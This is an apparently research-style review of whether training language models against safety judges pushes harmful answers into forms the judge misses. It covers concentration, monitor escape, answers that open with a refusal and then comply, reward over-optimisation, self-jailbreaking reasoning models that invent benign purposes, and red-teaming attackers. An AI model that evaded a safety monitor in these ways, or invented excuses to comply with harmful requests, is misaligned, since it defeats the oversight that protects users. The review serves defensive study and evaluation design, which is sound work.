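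Some evidence suggests that style affects Jev's confident errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev choose the better of two answers. Of its confident choices, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was. But when the right response was to refuse a request, Jev did about as well as GPT-6 even against a more elaborate wrong answer, so the weakness may not extend to harm detection. Guo and colleagues note that TypeSafe lists indirect meaning among Jev's known weaknesses, which fits Karne's results for other detectors.

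Simple additions don't mislead Jev in the same way. Lee and colleagues appended an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to the harmful answers. At most 1.7% of the correct verdicts changed, and none of the confident ones did. Like the additions that Zhou and colleagues tested, these leave the answer itself unchanged, so the results are weak evidence of how Jev would judge an answer written entirely in another register.

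### Share and amount

Lee and colleagues used two measures to track confident misses during training. Both depend on a reference judge that labels which answers are harmful but does not affect the reward.

gate-pass rate = confidently passed harmful answers / all harmful answers

passed-harm rate = confidently passed harmful answers / all answers to harmful prompts

Both rates cover only answers to harmful prompts. The gate-pass rate is the share of the remaining harmful answers that Jev confidently passes. The passed-harm rate is the share of all answers that are harmful and that Jev confidently passes, so it equals the gate-pass rate multiplied by the fraction of answers that are harmful.

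Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the main reference judge and counted only its "unsafe" label as harm, not its "controversial" label. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a second reference. They compared the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

In the main Llama run, Qwen3Guard rated 10.3% of the early answers to harmful prompts unsafe, and 3.0% of the late ones. Jev confidently passed 14.3% of the early unsafe answers and 18.1% of the late ones. The share of all answers to harmful prompts that were unsafe and confidently passed therefore fell by 64%, from 1.48% to 0.54%. The share that were unsafe and that Jev flagged or was unsure about fell by 72%.

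Lee and colleagues call this pattern concentration. Training removes the harm that the judge detects faster than the harm it misses, so the missed harm makes up a growing share of what remains, even as the total shrinks. In escape, the model shifts its harmful answers into forms the judge doesn't detect, so the amount of harm that the judge confidently passes grows. A rising gate-pass rate can occur in either case.

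### Results by type of reward

These are the rates for ten of the runs. Rows with the same reward and model differ only in the random seed.

| Reward | Trained model | Gate-pass rate, Qwen3Guard | Passed-harm rate, Qwen3Guard | Passed-harm rate, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | Llama | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| | Llama | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
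| | Qwen | 11.9% → 26.4% | 1.62% → 1.19% | 0.97% → 0.56% |
| | Qwen | 8.7% → 12.2% | 1.14% → 0.45% | 1.43% → 0.45% |
| Jev, probability, plus helpfulness | Llama | 16.1% → 15.2% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41% |
| | Llama | 10.9% → 27.8% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.84% → 0.45% |
| Jev, yes or no | Llama | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| | Llama | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
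| WildGuard, probability | Llama | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| | Llama | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. But they made up a larger share of the remaining harmful responses in nine of the 11. With gpt-oss as the reference, passed harmful responses became less common in ten runs. This is fairly consistent evidence, across two models and two versions of Jev, that the remaining harm became concentrated in responses Jev confidently passed.

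The intervals behind these verdicts account for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs, which can be large. In the second Llama run in the table, the model gave harmful answers to 28.7% of HarmBench requests before training, 3.3% after 100 steps, 1.3% after 200 and 15.3% after 300.

In two Llama runs, Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's verdict, so an answer earned 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below 50% and 0 otherwise. With nothing else changed, confidently passed harm now rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Both rises were significant and met the criterion for escape. The HarmBench rate still fell to about 16%, so a team that checked only HarmBench would probably have been satisfied.

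The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose that seven of the eight answers to a prompt are harmless and Jev gives each a 1% probability of harm, while the eighth is harmful but gets only 6%. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.94. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference, giving the harmful answer an advantage of about −2.5. With rounded verdicts, all eight answers earn 1 and have an advantage of zero, so nothing discourages the harmful one. In practice, the rewards for harmless answers would also vary a little, which would weaken the effect. The argument also holds only if Jev still tends to give harmful answers a higher probability of harm than harmless ones when it considers both safe.

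Lee and colleagues found that 92% of the groups of eight had identical rewards when the reward was yes-or-no, compared with 70% to 75% when it was the probability. They also suggest that the remaining groups produced an oversized signal because their rewards were more spread out. But GRPO divides by that spread, so it is less clear that this would matter.

Jev's yes-or-no reward has been tried only on Llama. When GPT-4o-mini gave the yes-or-no verdicts instead, passed harm also rose in two other Llama runs, though not significantly, and fell slightly in the corresponding Qwen runs. The form of the reward is therefore a plausible cause of the escape, but two runs on one model can't establish a general rule.

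### Answers that open with a refusal

When WildGuard provided the reward, the two reference judges gave different results. As judged by Qwen3Guard, harmful answers fell from 8.8% to 0.4% of answers to harmful prompts in one run and from 10.1% to 0.6% in the other, while the passed-harm rate hardly changed. As judged by gpt-oss, the passed-harm rate rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in the first run, which is significant, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the second, which isn't.

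Most of the answers behind the rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. In the first run, WildGuard confidently passed 310 late answers that gpt-oss judged harmful, and Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of them unsafe. Both trained models also scored worse than the original Llama on StrongREJECT.

This matches the weakness that Feng and colleagues had traced to WildGuard's training data, which can teach a guard to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. The trained model seems to have learned to exploit this weakness from its rewards alone. This result is the study's best evidence that training against a detector can change how a model words its harmful answers.

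The change is in the form of the answer, not its register, since a model can begin with a refusal and then continue as a chatty friend or as a pharmacologist. The result makes it more believable that a model would drift towards a register the judge favours, because the mechanism would be the same, but it isn't an example of that drift.

Whether an experiment detects escape can depend on the reference judge. With Qwen3Guard alone, Lee and colleagues would have seen no escape. The Qwen team found a similar disagreement between judges when it added helpfulness to the reward in its own training experiment. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the resulting model's answers safe, while a large Qwen model rated 86.5% safe.

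### What people made of the disputed answers

Lee and colleagues asked two people to label 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs, both with Jev's probability as the reward. Sixty were answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of these 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5% to 23%), and for two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe. Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, therefore overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

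The two annotators had low agreement about what was harmful, with a kappa of 0.21. They gave the same label to about 85% of the answers they both judged, but most of those were plainly harmless, so much of the agreement could be chance. The final label followed one designated annotator. A third of the disputed passes were called harmful by at least one annotator. The two never both called a confident miss harmful.

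Ten of the answers that Jev confidently passed had a final label of "harmful". GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one. Even the best judges may miss the same kinds of harm as Jev. But one annotator had not called any of these answers harmful, so the judges may simply have agreed with that annotator.

The audit also gives a rough idea of how much harm both Jev and Qwen3Guard miss. About 95% of the answers that both called safe were refusals. People labelled two of the 83 non-refusals in the sample harmful, which works out at about 0.1% of all the answers both judges passed. In the same runs, the passed-harm rate measured with Qwen3Guard was about 1%. If only a ninth of that is real harm, the true rate is also about 0.1%. The harm that both judges miss could therefore be as large as the harm the measure is meant to track.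 Each estimate rests on two answers, so this is only a warning.

All the audited answers come from the end of training, so they can't show whether real harm fell. None comes from the runs that used a yes-or-no reward or WildGuard. The evidence of escape in those runs therefore comes only from one reference judge or the other, and nobody has confirmed it by reading the answers.

### The rise on health prompts

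After seeing the results, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label each harmful prompt as medical, mental health or other. The two health groups made up 479 of the 4,800 prompts.

In two runs with the yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on health prompts, but by only 1.1 and 1.2 points on other prompts. The rise on health prompts was significant in both runs and in the four Llama runs where GPT-4o-mini gave some or all of the verdicts. The rise on other prompts wasn't significant in any of these six runs.

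Most of the additional passed harm was on subjects other than health, even though the result looks like evidence that training pushes harm towards medicine, where the existing guards that Choi and colleagues tested missed a good deal. Health prompts are only a tenth of the total, and they contributed about 0.5 of the 1.5-point rise in one run and 0.7 of the 1.7-point rise in the other.

The early figures also come from only 54 to 59 health prompts per run. Lee and colleagues shuffled the prompts by seed, so runs with the same seed probably used the same prompts in the same order. If the early health prompts happened to be easy to refuse, every run with that seed would show a rise. In that case, the six significant results would be closer to two independent observations than to six.

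Gpt-oss's estimates on health prompts rose in five of the six runs, but not significantly. The human audit included only 34 answers to health prompts, all from runs with the probability reward. The team says that it made the split after the fact and that the result depends on one reference judge. The result is a good reason to run a study on health prompts, but it does not yet establish an effect.

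### Whether the answers changed register

The health split sorts prompts by topic, and no one measured the register of the answers. A question about skipping medication counts as a health prompt even if the model replies in a friendly, informal tone, and an answer on a non-health topic such as tax fraud can be as dry as a case report.

Several things could have caused the rise without any change in register. The model may have answered more of the health questions it had previously refused. Jev may be worse at recognising medical harm in any wording. The two judges may also apply different content rules. Jev judged whether an answer meaningfully helps to cause harm, whereas Qwen3Guard's rules list categories such as self-harm and sexual content, and its violence category includes depictions of violence. A drift towards clinical prose would also fit the numbers, but they don't support it more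 than the other explanations.

Concentration can even look like drift. Suppose a model starts with 90 harmful answers in plain wording, which the judge flags, and 10 in clinical wording, which it passes. If training removes 80% of the plain ones and half of the clinical ones, 18 and 5 remain. The clinical share of harmful answers has risen from 10% to 22%, although the model now writes half as many of them as before in clinical wording. Someone who read only the harmful answers from the end of the run could easily conclude that the model had learned to use clinical wording.

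The opposite error is also possible, because the reference judge, Qwen3Guard, has weaknesses of its own, including one that Karne found with indirect wording. If training had made harmful answers vaguer or more clinical, Qwen3Guard might have stopped flagging them, which would also explain the fall in the passed-harm rate. The harm in many clinical and fictional texts depends on context, and Qwen3Guard would probably label such answers "controversial", which Lee and colleagues counted as safe.

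Answer length was the only feature of style that the team measured, and it changed a great deal. On ordinary instructions, Llama's answers averaged 444 tokens before training, and 183 and 283 after training with Jev's probability. Adding a reward for helpfulness brought them back to just over 300. So this kind of training can alter how a model writes, even on prompts that have nothing to do with harm. But shorter answers aren't necessarily more clinical, and the team didn't report the length of answers to harmful prompts. Detecting register drift would require classifying the register of answers to the same harmful prompts before and after training, including the answers that every judge passed.

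## Other training runs in which a model's style changed

Nobody measured register in the Jev runs, but other training runs offer indirect evidence on whether training changes a model's style and which styles it shifts toward.

### When the reward stops tracking quality

When a model is trained to raise a score that measures quality imperfectly, the score may eventually keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to score well with one of the smaller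 models, the proxy, and tracked the score the large model gave its answers, which they called the gold score.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. In reinforcement learning it followed the curve

gold score = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, a measure of how far the model's output has moved. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), and training beyond that point makes the model worse.

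Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Over-optimisation could explain why harmful answers to HarmBench requests became more common again late in one of the Jev runs, but the evidence comes from that run alone.

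*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation. The effect of the amount of preference data on over-optimisation is still unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law for its effect.

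### Why a register gap gives training a direction

Random errors in a reward waste effort but needn't do worse than that. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

Noise slows the gold score's rise but can't make the score fall. The gold score did fall in the experiments, so the proxies' errors must have been of some other kind. One possibility is that the proxies systematically overrated a recognisable type of answer.

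A register gap is a systematic error. Suppose that a safety judge gives harmful answers in clinical wording a reward δ higher than equally harmful answers in plain wording. In the standard analysis of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best the trained model can do is to give each answer y a probability proportional to

starting probability(y) × exp(reward(y) / λ),

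where λ is the strength of the penalty. Among harmful answers, the odds of clinical wording are then multiplied by exp(δ/λ). With δ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, that is about 7.4, enough to raise the clinical share of harmful answers from 10% to 45%. Errors unrelated to register would on average favour both wordings equally and leave the share unchanged.

This calculation concerns only the mix of harmful answers. If refusals earn more than either kind of harmful answer, both kinds become rarer, and the result is the concentration that Lee and colleagues described. Real training runs also stop well short of this theoretical optimum. But the same pressure could affect harmless answers. Some guards give lower harm scores to all indirect text, so a model might gain a little reward by writing more of its answers indirectly.

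Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report results in line with this argument in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They found that models can learn during training to evade monitors with systematic flaws, while simulated monitors with random errors were more robust.

A small bias in a reward can change a commercial model's style. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant for good answers unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about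 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The habit also spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training, although a favourite word is much narrower than a register.

### Toxicity classifiers and minority dialects

Two 2021 studies of "detoxification" provide the best early evidence that a classifier's errors can pass into a language model. In both studies, the models produced less abusive text but got worse at handling some harmless language.

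In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used three methods to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. They filtered out of its training data the web pages that Perspective API scored as toxic, rejected outputs that a second classifier scored as toxic, and steered the model's activations away from toxicity as it wrote. With all three methods together, the share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 87% to 8%, by Perspective's scores.

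Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity. After strong detoxification, though, Perspective still scored some continuations as highly toxic, and the raters judged most of these harmless. Many of these false alarms mentioned an identity. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text, more so for some kinds of text than others. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the models trained on filtered data did worse on those about women. The original model already had more trouble predicting tweets in African-American English than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

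Welbl and colleagues used tweets in each dialect as prompts and scored the continuations. The classifier seems to have detected a difference between the dialects that people didn't.

| Model | Measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Prompts with a toxic continuation, by Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Heavily filtered | Prompts with a toxic continuation, by Perspective | 22% | 14% |
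| Original | Average human toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Heavily filtered | Average human toxicity score (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human scores are based on 100 samples per cell. That may be too few to detect a small difference, but the scores do not support the large difference measured with Perspective.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The study measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Detoxifying the model by steering its activations multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, whose strength could be varied, perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English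 at the start and almost 400 times at the strongest setting. The last figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because strong settings of this method left the model barely able to predict any of the tweets. However, the gap grew with detoxification strength under every method.

Xu and colleagues blame the classifiers' training data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English had often marked it as toxic, and words for minority groups appear often in toxic examples because many abusive comments target those groups. The classifiers learned both patterns, and detoxification passed them on to the language models.

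In these studies, the classifiers' false alarms pushed models away from a dialect. A register gap would instead pull a model toward the register in which the classifier misses harm, but in both cases the model moves toward wording that scores better. The analogy is limited because a dialect is not a register and neither team used the classifier's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Most of their evidence on dialects is also about how well the models predict other people's text, not how they write.

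Welbl and colleagues explain why prediction is a poor guide to what a model writes. They prove that an output filter that accepts at least a share ε of samples can raise the loss (the average prediction error per token) on a text of n tokens by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε.

If a filter accepts only 1% of 100-token samples, the limit is about 0.05. By comparison, heavy filtering of the training data raised the loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic web pages. A filter could therefore remove almost everything a model writes in one style and hardly affect this measure.

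*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. The study compared texts in African-American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African-American Language texts and frequently gave them lower scores. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African-American Language. This is evidence of a pressure on style, although the study did not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

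### Dense, noun-heavy prose after ordinary tuning

A model's style can also become more academic for reasons unrelated to a safety judge. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, blogs, academic prose and film scripts. They asked each model to write 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the results with what the human authors had written next, counting 66 features of grammar and style that Douglas Biber had used to study registers.

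GPT-4o used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often as human writers did. It used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances") 5.3 times as often. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, which Meta had trained to follow requests and answer questions, showed similar patterns. The base versions, which only continue text, were much closer to the human rates. Model size made little difference, so the tuning looks like the main cause.

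Reinhart writes on the page *LLM style* that the models favour "a more academic style", even when the prompt is fiction or a TV script. This describes their nouns well, but not everything else. GPT-4o used the passive without an agent ("the samples were heated"), which is common in scientific prose, about half as often as the human authors. It also used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" more than 150 times as often as they did, and these words suit novels better than academic papers. The models had acquired a style of their own that overlaps with academic prose.

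Later studies mostly agree. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also describes dense prose full of nouns, and reports that prompting changed some of its features only marginally. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone. When the researchers asked models for minimal edits to existing essays, pronouns still fell by 31% to 56%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Model-written scientific text had denser vocabulary and more elaborate sentences, but human scientists used more compounds and dates, partly because models often remove references.

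Given these findings, if a model's answers contain more nouns and fewer pronouns after training against a safety judge, the judge may not have contributed to the change. A test for register drift caused by the judge has to subtract the change that the same training would produce without it. Comparing base and tuned versions of Llama doesn't give a clean estimate of that change, because companies usually include some safety training in the tuning, and Reinhart and colleagues note that the details aren't public.

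A loss of variety isn't a reliable sign of a judge's influence either. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), instruction-tuned models from 2025 wrote news with a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older models did, while human news writing hardly changed.

### Benign purposes that models supply themselves

Ordinary training can also change how a model interprets a harmful request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Developers had made these models by training chat models further on mathematics, science or code. The original chat models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, while the reasoning models did so for between 60% and 95%.

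In many of these cases, the model's reasoning gave the request an innocent purpose that the user had never stated, such as research, education or fiction. This happened in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify such reasoning, and its labels closely matched their own on 250 examples.

The models hadn't simply copied these excuses from their new training data. Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases in the roughly 1,000 examples used to train one of them, s1.1. The models could also still recognise harm. They classified at least 95% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly, and in more than 85% of the cases with an invented excuse, their reasoning also described the request as harmful.

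The excuse might be a by-product of a decision the model had already made. Yong and Bach found evidence for this in s1.1, which reasoning training had made more inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning. But they also found that the model's internal estimate of harmfulness fell after it wrote an excuse, and that raising this estimate could restore refusals. The earlier inclination and the excuse probably both contribute to compliance.

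An invented purpose could easily affect the register of an answer, though Yong and Bach didn't analyse how the final answers were written. A model that has concluded a request is for a novel may well answer with a scene from one. A reasoning model could therefore start to write more of its harmful answers as fiction or teaching material even when no judge had rewarded it for doing so. A test would need to subtract this change too. It may be easy to prevent, since adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of s1.1 raised its refusal rate above 95%.

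### Models trained to find failures

Some researchers train two models, an attacker and a defender, against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful requests and gets a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer. The defender gets a reward for answering safely. These experiments show how a model's wording changes when its reward depends on a detector's verdict.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the attacker's rewrites into 20 types at regular points in training. An attacker that began as an ordinary chat model increasingly relied on a few types, while one first trained on examples of rewritten requests developed a broader mix, with more claims that the request was legitimate. Such claims are stated purposes, not registers. They also had to work on the defender, so their increase doesn't mean that they misled Qwen3Guard, which judged the answers.

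Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, offer a formal definition of this kind of narrowing, which they call strategy collapse. They divide attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 subjects and 10 styles. An attacker has collapsed when a few cells dominate and

H(p) / log 120 < τ, with H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks in cell i, H is the entropy of the mix, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The ratio is 1 if the attacks are spread evenly over all the cells and 0 if they all fall in one. Yu and colleagues added a reward for using neglected cells and compared their attacker with the one from *MAGIC* over the last 15 training steps. The last two columns below are calculated from the entropies. The final column gives the number of equally used cells that would have the same entropy.

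| Attacker | Cells used | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Equivalent number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 46% | 3.38 | 0.71 | 29 |
| DACE | 88% | 3.46 | 0.72 | 32 |

The DACE attacker used almost twice as many cells, but the normalised entropies are nearly identical, so most of its attacks must still have fallen in a fairly small number of cells. By the paper's own definition, MAGIC had hardly collapsed more than DACE. The strategy labels for DACE also came from the attacker's own output, while the researchers classified MAGIC's attacks afterwards.

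Normalised entropy would help check whether a chat model was narrowing to fewer registers, but it can't show which registers the model favours. A model that writes 90% of its answers in plain wording and 10% in clinical wording has the same entropy as one with the proportions reversed.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, also found that attacker models settled on a few easy subjects when a safety classifier supplied the reward, even with training methods designed to encourage variety. The attacks covered more subjects when the team periodically retrained the target model to refuse the attacks found so far, because familiar subjects then stopped earning a reward. This suggests that a model keeps using whatever wording or subject is rewarded until the reward changes.

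These results are a poor guide to how chat models will behave, because the attackers were rewarded for finding failures and so had a constant reason to search for new ones. A chat model trained against a safety judge can usually get nearly full reward on a harmful request by refusing. It has a reason to change register only on the requests it still answers, and only if the judge scores one wording as safer than another.

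## How to test whether training moves a model toward a register

No published study appears to have measured the register of a model's answers before and after training against a harm detector known to miss more harm in some registers than in others. The experiment described here is a proposal. Researchers would first measure how much harm a detector misses in each register. They would then train a model with that detector as the reward and track the register of the model's answers to harmful and harmless prompts.

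### Migration and selection

The experiment needs a measure that separates a change in register from a general fall in harm. Passed harm is the share of answers to harmful prompts that are harmful and that the detector passes as safe:

passed harm = harmful share × Σ over registers (register's share of harm × its miss rate).

The sum is the detector's overall miss rate. It matches the gate-pass rate of Lee and colleagues, and the product matches their passed-harm rate, except that the formula counts every miss while they count only confident ones.

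Suppose that a detector misses 40% of harmful answers in clinical wording and 10% of those in plain wording, and that two training runs start from the same model.

| | Clinical harm | Plain harm | Clinical share of harm | Overall miss rate | Passed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| After run A | 2.0% | 2.0% | 50% | 25% | 1.0% |
| After run B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |

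Before training, for example, passed harm is 10% × (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%) = 1.3%. In both runs passed harm falls while the overall miss rate rises to 25%, so both would count as concentration by Lee and colleagues' two measures. But after run A the model gives harmful clinical answers twice as often as before, which doubles passed clinical harm from 0.4% to 0.8%. The total still falls because passed plain harm drops from 0.9% to 0.2%.

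Run A shows migration, in which harmful answers become more common in a register the detector judges poorly. Run B shows selection, in which harm becomes rarer in both registers but falls faster in the one the detector judges well. Migration is more worrying if training continues. After run A, plain wording contributes only 0.2 points of passed harm, so a further rise of more than half a point in clinical harm would increase total passed harm even if all the plain harm disappeared.

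Harmful answers in clinical wording can become more common after training in two ways. The model may switch to clinical wording on prompts that it already answered harmfully in plain wording, or it may start giving harmful clinical answers to prompts that it used to refuse. Only the first is purely a change of wording, since the second could mean that the model has become more willing to discuss certain topics. Sampling several answers to each prompt before and after training would show how much of the increase comes from each.

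The miss rates can change too. If run B had kept the same mix of registers but raised the miss rate for plain harm from 10% to 40%, passed harm would be 0.64% instead of 0.4%. Something like this probably happened when WildGuard supplied the reward and the trained models learned to open harmful answers with a refusal. Researchers would have to remeasure the miss rates on the trained model's own answers.

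### Paired texts with equal harm

The gap should be measured on sets of matched texts like those proposed for retraining a guard. Each set would contain one answer, harmful or harmless, written in all five registers. People who don't know which version is the original would label each one for harm and for how much usable detail it contains. Only sets whose versions match on both labels would be used.

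Natural texts can't replace these pairs, as a study of fake-news detection illustrates. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four language models whether genuine news articles were real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called 17.5% of the entertainment articles and 7.4% of the hard news articles fake. GPT-5.2 had a similar gap (20.9% and 12.1%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no clear gap.

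To test whether gossipy style explained the gap, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles as hard news. DeepSeek's false alarm rate stayed at 10%, with three errors corrected and three new ones. GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%, but with only two errors corrected and seven new ones, the rise could be chance. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that style was the cause. Content is a likelier cause, since the models often described claims about a celebrity's private life as impossible to verify. A harm detector could react to a text's subject in the same way.

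The collection that a text comes from can matter even more than its register. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook prose, then varied the specialty, register and collection one at a time. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.03 on average for unfamiliar specialties, by about 0.10 when the same facts were written as patient questions, clinical notes or slangy posts, and by 0.21 on a different collection of exam questions. These probes detect errors rather than harm, but anyone who tests a harm detector with clinical texts from one source and plain texts from another could mistake a difference between the sources for an effect of register.

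Rewriting can introduce errors by making a text milder. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase offensive sentences, without telling it to tone them down. Ten specialists in linguistics then rated the originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale from polite to taboo, without knowing which was which. On average, taboo sentences became 1.7 levels milder and derogatory ones 0.9. Dangerous instructions could still be harmful after paraphrasing, but hate speech might lose what made it harmful.

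Models can also correct errors in the text they rewrite. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto needed the wrong answers to keep their medical errors, but their rewriter silently fixed them unless its instructions included an example of an error left in place. In a harm test, the same behavior would turn dangerous advice into sound advice that was still labeled "harmful". The team had two language models from other developers check the rewrites. At one threshold, GPT-5 Nano rejected 40% of the rewritten wrong answers and Grok 4.3 rejected only one. Dropping the rejected rewrites hardly changed the measured gap, and a second rewriter gave a similar gap (0.08). But such disagreement between checkers is a good reason to have people read the pairs.

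Careful rewriting instructions may also preserve too much of the original wording. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras and colleagues told their rewriter to keep the original keywords. This helps hold the harm fixed, but a clinical rewrite normally replaces everyday words with technical ones, so such a test would overestimate a detector that relies on keywords.

Detecting a ten-point gap takes more pairs than the 50 harmful answers in that study would provide. If a detector catches the original but misses the rewrite in 15% of pairs, and does the reverse in 5%, about 155 pairs give an 80% chance of a significant result. Each text should go through the detector several times, because some verdicts change even when the text doesn't. Zhou and colleagues scored each original three times to measure this background rate, and counted an effect only if its confidence interval lay above it. When Lai reran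 DeepSeek on the 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly called fake, 94 got a different verdict. The rate for all articles would be lower, since unstable verdicts are more likely to be errors.

The pairs should also be used to measure the average difference in score. If the reward is one minus the probability of harm, clinical wording raises the reward whenever it lowers that probability, even if the verdict stays the same. A detector could therefore have equal miss rates in two registers and still move a model from one to the other.

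### The training runs and their controls

The proposal has four kinds of training run, which would all use the same reward on harmless prompts and differ only in how they score answers to harmful ones.

| Run | Reward on harmful prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The detector with the measured gap | Shows whether the model's register changes |
| No safety reward | None | Shows the change of style that the rest of the training causes |
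| Balanced detector | The same detector, retrained on matched wordings | Shows the effect of safety training without the gap |
| Enlarged gap | The test detector plus a small bonus for clinical wording | Shows whether the experiment can detect drift at all |

The run without a safety reward is necessary because ordinary tuning already moves models toward dense, noun-heavy prose. But it is a poor baseline for the amount of harm. A model trained without this reward may give more harmful answers in every register, so it could give more harmful answers in clinical wording than the test run does, even if the test run shows migration. The run is a more useful baseline for the share of harmful answers that use clinical wording. Suppose the odds of clinical wording among harmful answers rise ninefold in the test run, as they do in runs A and B, and 1.5-fold without a safety reward. The safety reward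 would then account for a sixfold rise.

The balanced detector gives the fairer comparison of the amount of harm, if it is about as strict overall as the original. Retraining may narrow the gap without closing it. When Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto trained their probes equally on all four registers, the probes recovered about two thirds of the AUROC they had lost outside textbook prose, and lost at most 0.03 on textbook prose. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the paired test on the balanced detector before using it as a control.

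In every run, the model should answer the same held-out prompts at several points in training, so that the topics stay constant. Lee and colleagues' early and late answers probably came from different prompts, because training ended before it had used the whole pool. The analysis should also compare registers within each topic. Otherwise, a model that stopped giving harmful answers about fraud but not about medicines would seem more clinical without changing how it writes about either.

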